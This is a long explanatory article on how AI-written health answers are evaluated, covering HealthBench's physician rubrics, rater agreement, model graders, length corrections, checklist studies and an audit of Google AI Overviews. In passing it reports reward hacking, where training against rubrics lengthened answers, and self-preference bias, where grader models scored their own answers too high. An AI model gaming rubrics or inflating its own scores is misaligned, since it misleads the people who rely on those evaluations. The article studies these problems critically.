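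Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in all for judging the replies to the conversations, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Points are positive for things the answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid. In examples from Agnoli and colleagues, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for telling someone who missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose.

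About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. The rest cover whether the answer takes the person's situation into account, communicates well and follows instructions.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across 3,671 conversations. They describe important general behaviors, such as sending someone to emergency care when necessary. At least two physicians had to validate these criteria, so they depend less on one doctor's opinion than the other criteria do.

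### A separate list for every question

Google's raters apply the same general standard to every page, so they can rate a page about any subject as soon as it appears. HealthBench's list of criteria for the insulin question can't be used for a question about burns, so someone has to write a new one. The advantage of a separate list is that the person or model marking the answer has specific points to check.

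Agnoli and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews shows how much results can depend on whether a criterion is general or specific to the question. One of HealthBench's general criteria requires an answer to be free of factual errors, and 93.4% of the AI Overviews marked against it passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the answers to those questions contained at least one such claim. The figure was 28% among answers that had passed the general check.

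One of these claims was that a patient should have blood levels checked every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days. A grader with the physician's criterion only has to find the words "every two weeks" and doesn't need to know about the drug, as with TREC's recorded answers.

Expert criteria also seem better than ones a model writes for itself. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones improved graders' accuracy by about 27%.

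A cheaper approach is to have a model draft the criteria and physicians correct them. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) did this to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Physicians rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The model was good at replacing names of medicines and institutions, but it tended to add detail. Physicians still had to cut redundant criteria and change the points.

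### What one score hides

Here are four invented criteria for the question about a baby with a fever.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says a baby under three months with a temperature of 100.4°F (38°C) or higher needs medical care right away | +7 |
| Lists other warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +5 |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | +3 |
| Says to give ibuprofen more often than every six hours | −8 |

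The invented AI Overview in the previous section recommended fluids, got the ibuprofen wrong and left out the warning about young babies. Suppose a new version adds that warning but keeps the dosing mistake. It now meets the criteria worth +7, +3 and −8. HealthBench adds these up and divides by the total of the positive points:

(7 + 3 − 8) / (7 + 5 + 3) = 2 / 15, or 13%

The original version gets (3 − 8) / 15, or −33%. HealthBench allows negative scores for single answers and only prevents the overall average from falling below zero.

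A score of 13% looks suitably bad for an answer with a dangerous mistake. But compare three other possible answers.

| Answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All the right advice, plus the ibuprofen mistake | (7 + 5 + 3 − 8) / 15 | 47% |
| Only the warning about young babies | 7 / 15 | 47% |
| Fluids and other warning signs, but nothing about young babies | (5 + 3) / 15 | 53% |

The first answer could lead a parent to give too much ibuprofen. The second gets the same score, but its only problem is a lack of detail. The third gets the highest score, although the parents of a six-week-old might read it and decide to wait until morning to seek care. The total score doesn't show which of these problems an answer has, and averaging thousands of totals makes the problems even harder to see.

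Researchers can count the worst errors separately. Hisada and colleagues found that leading commercial models received 34 to 42 penalties of 8 to 10 points, while smaller models received 74 to 95. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a stricter rule and gives an answer zero if it contains any safety-critical error. Under that rule, the first answer in the table would get 0% and the second would keep its 47%.

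That seems closer to how a patient would see it, but it lets a single negative criterion reduce an excellent answer's score to zero, even if the grader misread a sentence or the physician wrote a bad criterion.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria for each case, instead gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10. This screens out answers that cover too little, but an answer could meet 25 criteria and still contain something dangerous.

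An average score also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. This variation matters because someone who asks about chest pain gets one answer, which could be worse than the model's average. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance.

### How often physicians agree

OpenAI uses its own model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers. The model receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks each criterion as met or not met. To test this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 of the physicians, who marked answers against the consensus criteria.

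Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In almost every case, two physicians had judged the same answer against the same criterion, and in 22.5% of cases the physicians did not all agree. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time. If every case is treated as having two raters, Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.36, which is low for qualified doctors answering yes or no.

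*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, discusses the risk of a grader that approves everything. Such a grader would match the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 has a macro-F1 of 0.709 when its marks are compared with physicians' marks. Physicians compared with each other score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the judgements and got similar results: 0.707 for the model and 0.681 for the physicians.

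Physicians disagreed most about whether an answer had asked for missing information (30.0% of cases) and about emergency referrals (25.8%). They disagreed least about hedging, meaning how well an answer expressed uncertainty (19.2%). The disagreement about emergency referrals is concerning because mistakes there could do the most immediate harm.

Some of the disagreement came from the questions. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked information or had unclear wording, compared with 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. Writing fuller questions might therefore help, though Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only about 3% of the variation by missing information or unclear wording. Differences in strictness between individual physicians also explained little of the variation in their marks.

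OpenAI's check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for particular questions. Hisada and colleagues provide some evidence about the question-specific criteria. Pairs of Japanese physicians marked answers against the adapted criteria and agreed 75.6% of the time (kappa 0.51). The researchers then settled the disagreements and compared nine model graders with the final labels. All nine matched those labels better than the physicians had matched each other. The study covered only 77 conversations and didn't test GPT-4.1, but its results suggest that models can apply specific criteria at least as consistently as general ones.

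### Why matching physicians doesn't prove accuracy

A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no more medical knowledge than they do. Suppose two physicians give the same verdict 77.5% of the time. A model that gives their shared verdict when they agree, and sides with one of them at random when they split, would match each physician about 89% of the time (77.5% plus half of 22.5%).

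A bigger problem is that the physicians in these checks decided whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was medically right. If a criterion rewards bad advice, the physicians and the model can still agree perfectly that an answer deserves the points.

Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rather than from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice. One list both gave 7 points and deducted 10 for telling the patient to stop a medication. Other criteria were duplicates or broke off mid-sentence.

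A criterion that suits one country can also be wrong in another. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its criteria asked for Brazilian emergency numbers. When the researchers translated the conversation and criteria into Japanese without adapting them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the correct number in Japan, and scored 51%. The same answer scored 84% against criteria adapted for Japan.

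Across 18 models, translation alone hardly changed the ranking, so here too a stable ranking can hide many wrong marks.

### Whose opinion counts?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench relies too much on expert opinion. They say this could build individual doctors' habits and regional biases into the scores, and that the problem would be worst for poorer countries, whose diseases and guidelines get less attention. They want criteria tied to clinical guidelines, with more weight for stronger evidence. *GAPS* (2025) adds that nobody explains why one criterion is worth more than another.

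These complaints are fair, especially about the points. Whether an answer should lose 7 points or 10 for missing the warning about young babies is partly subjective, and the choice changes the score.

Having several physicians write the criteria doesn't fully solve the problem. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradictory +7 and −10 to several physicians writing criteria for the same conversation without reconciling them. In their own method, one specialist revised the whole list, two other physicians reviewed it independently, and a group settled any remaining issues.

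The consensus criteria are OpenAI's best answer to the worry that criteria reflect individual opinion, but models already score so high on them that the scores barely separate good models. In OpenAI's 2025 results, the older GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 95.7%. The consensus criteria also can't cover what is specific to each question.

There is also some evidence that the physicians' opinions mostly follow the guidelines. *Position* (2026) checks the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer test for questions from clinicians. It leaves out 150 criteria about things like formatting. Of the remaining 985, 881 (89%) had support in an authoritative guideline. Guidelines contradicted 28, didn't mention 67, and reported a lack of evidence or consensus for 9.

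An AI model did most of this matching and people verified it, and the paper gives a more cautious final figure of 86%. The check doesn't cover the original HealthBench, so it can't rule out more errors there. But it suggests that the physicians' criteria usually reflected accepted medicine. Guidelines also have gaps, and may never cover something like how to calm a person who is afraid of needles.

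### Do longer answers win?

An answer that mentions more things will usually meet more positive criteria. It is also more likely to contain a mistake, but only about 30% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' sample were negative. Those criteria penalize only mistakes that a physician anticipated, so a long answer may lose no points for other mistakes.

Training a model by rewarding it for meeting criteria can make its answers longer, but evidently doesn't always. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters when researchers rewarded it for meeting HealthBench criteria. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 tokens (short pieces of text) to 425 when researchers used human-written criteria as the reward.

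OpenAI introduced a correction for length with HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points out of 100, and one of 1,000 characters gains about 2.9. This adjustment reduces the reward for padding, but very short answers still tend to score badly. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on each case. It reports that the system's answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 because they left out required content, while answers between 4,000 and 5,000 characters averaged 0.71.

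That could be a flaw in the test or a sign that clinicians' questions need detailed answers. A parent with a feverish baby may be better off with four correct sentences than with two pages, and a correction based only on length treats useful and useless extra sentences the same.

### A developer's test of its own models

OpenAI built HealthBench, supplied the grader and uses the scores to promote its models. The Decoder reported one example in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 49%. Physicians who could use those models' answers scored 48%, so their changes didn't raise the score.

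A doctor who answers only "Go to the emergency room now" could be giving excellent advice and still miss most of the criteria, so this result doesn't show that the models were nearly four times as good as doctors.

OpenAI later ran a comparison that didn't depend on a model grader. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' and found fewer cases where they missed warning signs or a needed referral. This is stronger evidence than the 13%, but OpenAI again designed the study and doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model.

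Using a model as the grader creates another conflict of interest, because models tend to score their own answers too high. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and each other's HealthBench answers and compared the results with a majority vote of five graders. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high out of 100, and a small Google model scored its own nearly 11 points too high. The bias was stronger for negative criteria and for emergency referrals, where the stakes are high.

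OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b didn't do this, and rated both itself and GPT-5 slightly too low. The researchers didn't test GPT-4.1 as a grader and had no physician labels to compare with, so the size of any bias in OpenAI's official scores is unknown.

OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and criteria, so anyone can check its results with a different grader. Inspect Evals did this with a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored 32%, the same as in OpenAI's paper, but o3 scored about 50%, compared with 60% in the paper. The o3 run used only 250 conversations, so some of the gap may be chance. Scores from different graders still shouldn't go in the same ranking.

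Hisada and colleagues used a grader from the Chinese company Alibaba to mark answers against criteria they had adapted from OpenAI's. Two Anthropic models scored highest, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 62.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.3%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 57.4%.

### Scores since 2025

Scores on the original test rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, leaves more room for improvement. GPT-4o scored 0% on it, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 46.2%.

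HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Physicians again wrote separate criteria for each case. *KMed-31B Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives these length-corrected scores for models answering without extended reasoning.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
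| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2 on the hard set, lower than GPT-5, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because GPT-5's was not corrected for length and GPT-5 was using extended reasoning.

The newer test is less useful for judging search answers because a cardiologist asking about a drug interaction can spot mistakes that a patient can't. The conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted all come from patients and other members of the public. Across the 18 models, the average score was lowest for context awareness, at 38%. This category covers skills such as noticing that a parent hasn't mentioned the baby's age.

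## Two experiments on question wording and rater expertise

HealthBench gives graders specific points to check, but it doesn't test whether narrow questions produce better ratings than broad ones, or whether raters need medical training. Two studies from 2025 offer some evidence. In one, researchers at Google replaced rating scales with long lists of yes/no questions and gave them to medical experts and non-experts. In the other, a university team had physicians rate the same answers both as a whole and one sentence at a time.

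### Turning a scale into yes/no questions

The Google team worked on metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. An AI model answered questions using people's own data, such as blood tests and fitness tracker readings. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how the team converted its scales. In the invented example below, a man with diabetes asks how to lower his blood sugar.

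1. The researchers start with a scale, such as "How well does the answer use his health data, from 1 to 5?" One rater chooses 4 because the answer mentions several test results. Another chooses 2 because it ignores his cholesterol.
2. They split the scale into yes/no questions. Does the answer mention his HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over two or three months)? His weight? His cholesterol? His sleep? His resting heart rate?
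3. An AI model reads the man's query, the answer and one yes/no question at a time, and decides whether that question is relevant. Here it might drop the one about heart rate.
4. A rater answers the remaining four. Three yeses give a score of 75%.

The rater no longer has to decide how much a missing cholesterol result matters. Individual mistakes also matter less, because misreading one of 20 questions changes the score by 5 points out of 100, while being off by one step on a five-point scale is equivalent to 25.

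To test the filter in step 3, three medical experts voted on which questions were relevant. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices matched the majority vote 77% of the time, with an F1 of 0.83. Raters agreed with each other about as much whether Gemini or the experts selected the questions, so Metwally and McDuff consider an imperfect filter good enough.

That may be true for average scores, but the filter does more harm by dropping a relevant question, which leaves that point unchecked, than by keeping an irrelevant one, which wastes a few seconds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that their own filter in *RubricsTree*, a later Google project with some of the same researchers, may leave out rare questions that are critical for safety. Gemini also saw the answer when it chose the questions, so it might have judged a topic irrelevant because the answer never mentioned it, even though a rater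 would need the question in exactly that case.

### What experts and non-experts gained

Raters agreed significantly more on the yes/no questions than on the scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is higher when differences in scores come more from the answers than from the raters.

Answering the full list of questions took people too long. The filter cut the time by more than half, making the method faster than using scales. Metwally and McDuff report that it halved rating time for both experts and non-experts.

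The team also tested whether the ratings would be lower for answers it had deliberately made worse. It chose 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or severe obesity from a study of about 1,500 people. For each person, a model wrote one answer with all their data and another after the team had removed key test results and told the model not to use personal health data. The yes/no scores were consistently lower for the second answer, while the difference on the scales was smaller and less reliable.

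However, an automated rater, not the experts or non-experts, evaluated these answers, so the test doesn't show whether a person without medical training would have noticed the problem.

The researchers had also made the answers worse by removing the information their questions checked for. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier method as suitable only for checking how well an answer covers the user's data. Suppose the man's answer says, "Your HbA1c of 8% is normal." That figure is well into the diabetic range, but an expert and a non-expert would both have to say yes when asked whether the answer mentions his HbA1c.

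### Rating whole answers and single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that patients had asked on the health app K Health. Each question had three answers, one from physicians, one from OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience with patients through a freelancing site for $25 an hour. Three physicians rated each answer.

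In the whole-answer format, the physicians rated how much they agreed that the answer was correct, relevant and clear about risks. In the sentence format, they saw the full answer but rated only one highlighted sentence at a time, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

The researchers randomized the question order and alternated between the formats. But each physician saw the same answers in both formats, so remembering an earlier rating could have influenced a later one.

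For the analysis, Bologna and colleagues reduced the original five grades to three and combined the sentence ratings into a single verdict on each answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risk if any sentence was about risks.

| Agreement between physicians (kappa) | Whole answer | Sentences, three grades | Sentences, combined verdict |
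|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Sentence ratings seem to work very well for correctness, but part of the improvement may come from the agreement statistic. The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would choose every label equally often. In the sentence format, the physicians rated nearly everything correct, with average scores of 0.93 to 0.99 for the three sources.

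Suppose two physicians each call 95 out of 100 answers correct, and they give the same rating to 94. Randolph's kappa is 0.88, about the same as in the study, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.37. Physicians can therefore agree that most medical advice is correct but still disagree about which advice is wrong.

Relevance is harder to judge one sentence at a time because sentences depend on each other. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic, and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. In one sentence of its answer, GPT-4 explained that the drug reduces oil in the skin. That sentence helps show why the drug isn't an antibiotic but answers neither question by itself, so one physician could reasonably call it relevant and another irrelevant. The answer as a whole clearly addresses both questions.

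When physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study, they gave the same whole-answer rating for risks only 47% of the time, compared with 97% for correctness. Six answers are too few to prove much, but the low figure suggests that different personal standards weren't the only reason physicians disagreed with each other about risks.

### Time, length and a model grader

Rating a whole answer took about four minutes, and rating its sentences took nearly eight. At $25 an hour, the two formats cost about $1.66 and $3.19 per answer. The physicians found the sentence format harder, but were about equally confident in both.

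Rating only three sentences reduced the cost to about that of rating the whole answer. The scores correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those from six sentences, so Bologna and colleagues recommend rating three to save money.

Rating a random sample of sentences from each answer is a sensible way to compare two AI models over hundreds of answers, but a poor way to decide whether a particular answer is safe. If an answer has eight sentences and one is dangerous, a random sample of three will miss it 63% of the time. Even raters who judge every sentence separately can miss an error that only appears when two sentences are read together, such as conflicting instructions about a dose.

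The format also changed which source scored highest for correctness. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 when raters judged them whole, well below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). When raters judged single sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama.

Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers favored longer ones, since Llama's answers were about 60% longer than the physicians'. If so, the sentence format is fairer. But those raters may also have noticed that a short answer lacked something important, which raters can't indicate by highlighting sentences. The study can't separate these explanations.

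The researchers also gave both sets of instructions to GPT-4o as a grader. It agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. When it used three grades, the sentence-level instructions improved its agreement on correctness and risks but reduced it on relevance. For the combined verdicts, those instructions reduced its agreement on correctness, relevance and risks.

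Bologna and colleagues recommend using a model to supplement physicians rather than replace them. That caution is sensible, especially for correctness, because a grader that approved everything would also have agreed with the physicians most of the time.

### When narrower questions help

Google asked raters more specific questions, while Bologna and colleagues had raters judge smaller pieces of text. "Does the answer say to stop taking Accutane if you become pregnant?" is a narrow question, but the rater must read the whole answer. "Does this sentence communicate the risks?" is still a broad question, even though it concerns only a few words.

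Narrow questions work best when the rater can settle them by finding something in the text. Zhang and colleagues' newer checklist agreed perfectly with an expert panel on answers about people's health data (kappa 1.00), but less well on answers about symptoms (0.72) and medical explanations (0.66). Only one of the six experts was a physician, so these results are weaker evidence about medical judgment than they might seem.

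Removing partial credit can also improve agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, found that macro-F1 between people and model graders rose from about 0.55 to 0.73 with two labels instead of three. Some of that increase is automatic, because random guessing among equally common labels would score about 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. A yes/no mark also loses information, because an answer that mentions a danger in passing gets the same yes as one that explains it properly.

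Clearer wording can make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI model rewrite the criteria that five AI graders disagreed about most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench conversations, neither kind of agreement improved.

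Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding examples and context to rubrics brought human and model scores closer together, although more complex rubrics tended to push them apart. They studied essay grading and instruction following, where a wrong score is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Better general instructions may help less in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas found that about 82% of the variation in physicians' disagreement on HealthBench was specific to the individual case. Raters can't learn from a general instruction whether a particular patient's headache needs a scan.

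### Why safety is hard to judge sentence by sentence

GPT-4's answer about Accutane warned of severe birth defects and said that women taking the drug must use two forms of birth control. Unlike Llama's answer, it didn't say to stop taking the drug immediately after becoming pregnant. Under Bologna and colleagues' rule for combining ratings, the sentence about birth defects was enough to give GPT-4's answer a passing rating on risks. Even if every sentence in the answer was correct, a pregnant woman who read it could still take another pill while waiting to see her doctor.

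Omissions like this may be the main danger in AI medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors were things the AI failed to recommend.

Wu and colleagues also show that safety can be split into parts if each part is an action the patient might need. For each case, physicians listed possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Specialists then rated how much good or harm each would do, so leaving out an important action counted as an error. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the specialists' ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. However, the cases came from doctors' consultations, which usually include much more information about the patient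 than a search query does.

Without a list like this, model graders are poor at finding omissions. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, had three models judge 540 answers in which clinicians had recorded missing information and how much harm it could cause. The models used a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a checklist written by a model for each question, but didn't do much better than chance with any of them. More detailed instructions made some graders flag more answers, but not the right ones. Newer models might do better, since the strongest one tested was GPT-5 Mini.

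Even when a grader model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only about a quarter of the time. In one example, the clinician marked the answer incomplete because it lacked a warning about lifting weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen. The model marked it incomplete because it lacked a warning about conditions such as preeclampsia, which causes dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. Counting these verdicts as agreement would hide the model's failure to identify the omission the clinician found.

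Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested model graders on AI-written notes of medical appointments. The graders were much better at spotting false statements than omissions. They improved when they first listed the facts in the appointment's transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the best version still found only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes.

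A search query has no such transcript, so someone has to supply the list.

### Who should write the checklist

Ordinary users are a poor choice for the medical part. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five people who had received professional nutrition advice and five AI models to write criteria for answers about diet. All three groups wrote a first set of criteria before seeing any answers and revised it after reading three.

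For a question about Crohn's disease, a dietitian specified how much the patient should drink, a layperson wanted a basic definition of the disease, and a model generated the criterion "clear, actionable dietary advice". A definition would make the answer easier to understand, but the model's criterion is so general that bad advice could meet it.

The difference was clearest on dietary safety. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about it before reading the answers and 2.0 afterwards. The models' average fell from 1.2 to 0.2, and the laypeople wrote none. When one answer recommended potentially harmful diets for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion against them, but the models didn't flag the problem. The models also tended to write criteria about things the answers already contained, so the checklist could miss what an answer left out.

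Models may be getting better at writing rating criteria. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a model each wrote criteria for ranking an AI system's outputs. At first, rankings based on different clinicians' criteria agreed more with each other than with those based on the model's. In later experiments, the two levels of agreement were about the same, partly because the clinicians' rankings had become less similar to each other. Even when the rankings are similar, a model's criteria could still omit the most important warning.

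A clinician should therefore decide what a health checklist must contain, ideally before seeing the answers, and a second clinician should review it. The second clinician might question the dietitian's rule that people with Crohn's disease should drink half an ounce of fluid per pound of body weight, which looks more like a general rule of thumb than a requirement for the disease. A model can draft the wording, and ordinary users can add points about clarity.

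### What a non-expert can judge

Once a clinician has written the checklist, much of the remaining work is careful reading, as it was for TREC's raters. The work for the question about a baby with a fever could be divided as follows.

| A trained non-expert can check | A clinician needs to decide |
|---|---|
| Does the answer say that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical care right away? | Which warnings must the answer include? |
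| Does it say to give ibuprofen more often than every six hours? | Which doses are safe, and for which children? |
| Does the cited page contain the same instruction? | Is advice that isn't on the checklist safe? |
| Is the answer easy to follow? | Could two reasonable instructions be dangerous together? |

Google used a similar division when it tested a personal health assistant. According to *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), users judged how effective they found its coaching, while a separate evaluation covered how well it followed expert coaching principles.

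Asking non-experts to judge the medical content directly is much riskier than giving them a checklist. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants rated even inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. A checklist helps because raters no longer have to rely on how valid or trustworthy an answer seems.

It would also help people like the Gemini contractors whom Google told to rate the parts of a specialist answer they understood. But if an answer told parents to cool their baby in an ice bath and the checklist didn't mention baths, the rater would need enough time to notice that sentence and a way to send it to a clinician.

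## Page checklists and physician rubrics applied to the same AI Overviews

Researchers had checklists for rating health websites long before search engines wrote answers. Someone without medical training can fill one in for almost any page, whereas a physician has to write HealthBench's criteria for each question. It also seems reasonable to expect better advice from an AI Overview with well-rated sources. Agnoli and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by applying two checklists for web pages and physicians' rubrics to the same AI Overviews.

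### What the checklists ask

The JAMA benchmarks come from a two-page editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1997. A page passes or fails on each of four points:

- *Authorship*: it names its authors and their credentials.
- *Attribution*: it gives references for its content.
- *Disclosure*: it reveals funding, advertising and conflicts of interest.
- *Currency*: it gives the dates when someone posted and updated it.

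The Health on the Net Code, or HONcode, began as a set of conditions for certifying health websites as trustworthy. Agnoli and colleagues used two of them, authority and complementarity. Authority means that a qualified person wrote or reviewed the page, or that a government or academic institution published it. Complementarity means that the page presents itself as a supplement to seeing a doctor. The researchers left out HONcode's attribution criterion because it duplicated JAMA's. The HONcode criterion closest to accuracy was justifiability, which concerns the evidence behind claims about treatments. They left it out too, because they couldn't score it reliably.

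A team led by Sasha Shepperd and Deborah Charnock developed a third checklist, *DISCERN* (1999), for written information about treatment choices. Raters answer 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, then give an overall rating. The first eight questions cover reliability, such as whether the aims are clear and the sources explicit. The other seven cover treatment, including its benefits and risks and what would happen without it.

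DISCERN was tested more thoroughly than most checklists. An expert panel drew up the criteria from a random sample of leaflets and other material on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, three conditions chosen because the strength of their medical evidence varied. When the developers measured agreement among different kinds of users, kappa was only 0.23 for members of self-help groups. Agreement was higher among people who had used the checklist before or worked with health information.

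DISCERN's developers tested its validity by asking participants in a questionnaire whether they thought the checklist was valid and useful. The answers were favorable, but they can't show that high-scoring material is medically correct. *Cannabis for pain*, a survey of online patient information, warns that DISCERN can't be used to judge scientific accuracy. *Large language models and child mortality* (2026) nevertheless uses it to rate AI-written answers under the heading "Reliability and accuracy", and describes it as suitable for non-experts without specialist help.

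The warning is right. Suppose a leaflet recommends butter for burns. It states its aims and date, cites old household manuals, describes the benefits of butter and one risk (greasy clothes), and mentions cold water as an alternative. A rater who knows nothing about burns could give it 4 or 5 on most questions.

DISCERN can still reveal some omissions. The invented AI Overview about a baby's fever would lose marks because it doesn't mention any risks of ibuprofen. But DISCERN wouldn't reveal that the time between doses was wrong.

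### How the test worked

Agnoli and colleagues started with HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and kept 3,611 English questions about health problems. They left out administrative tasks, such as writing a patient note, and questions too vague to answer. Over three days they sent the questions to Google word for word. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them, and the Overviews averaged 283 words.

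The researchers then made four measurements.

1. They checked how many of the top five ordinary results the AI Overview also cited. They stopped at five because earlier research suggested that few people read further.
2. A program scored the cited pages and the top five results on the JAMA and HONcode criteria.
3. HallOumi, an AI classifier from Oumi, judged whether each cited statement had support.
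4. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against the physicians' criteria, following HealthBench's own procedure.

For the checklists, the program passed a page on attribution if it had a list of references, one numbered citation, or at least two links to other websites in the article. Two links to online shops would apparently be enough. The program passed a page on disclosure if it had a link to a named policy, or one sentence of six words or more with suitable wording.

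The program agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgments (kappa 0.68). Those judgments covered only 29 pages from three questions, and the researchers seem to have used the same pages to adjust the rules, so agreement on new pages could be lower.

### Slightly weaker sources

Google's AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five search results, even though Overviews with citations had 8.5 sources on average. The table shows the average share of pages that met each criterion.

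| Criterion | Cited by AI Overviews | Top five results |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA authorship | 50% | 50% |
| JAMA attribution | 48% | 49% |
| JAMA disclosure | 32% | 35% |
| JAMA currency | 63% | 65% |
| HONcode authority | 59% | 64% |
| HONcode complementarity | 58% | 59% |

The differences in attribution, disclosure, currency and authority were statistically significant, but with 3,103 questions compared, even a gap of about one percentage point can be significant. The largest gap was in authority, which is consistent with the kinds of publisher that appeared. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the top five results but 4.7% of the AI Overviews' sources, while WebMD supplied 1.4% of the top five results and 2.0% of the AI Overviews' sources. Part of this may be because the AI Overviews cited more pages, so they had room for websites that would rank sixth or lower.

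AI Overviews cited no sources in 6.4% of answers to questions the researchers classed as low risk and 17.6% of answers to high-risk ones. The gap was much smaller, 4.3% against 7.5%, among single questions of 44 words or fewer. Much of the overall gap therefore seems to come from long questions and conversations that people would be less likely to type into a search box.

### Correcting the grounding score

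The AI Overviews contained 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point. HallOumi could check only about half of them. The rest were factual statements without a citation (20.8%), headings or conversational text (17.8%), and statements for which the researchers couldn't read all the pages they needed (10.9%).

HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. To see how reliable this figure was, two people judged 100 statements, one taking 60 and the other 40.

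| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Person: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |

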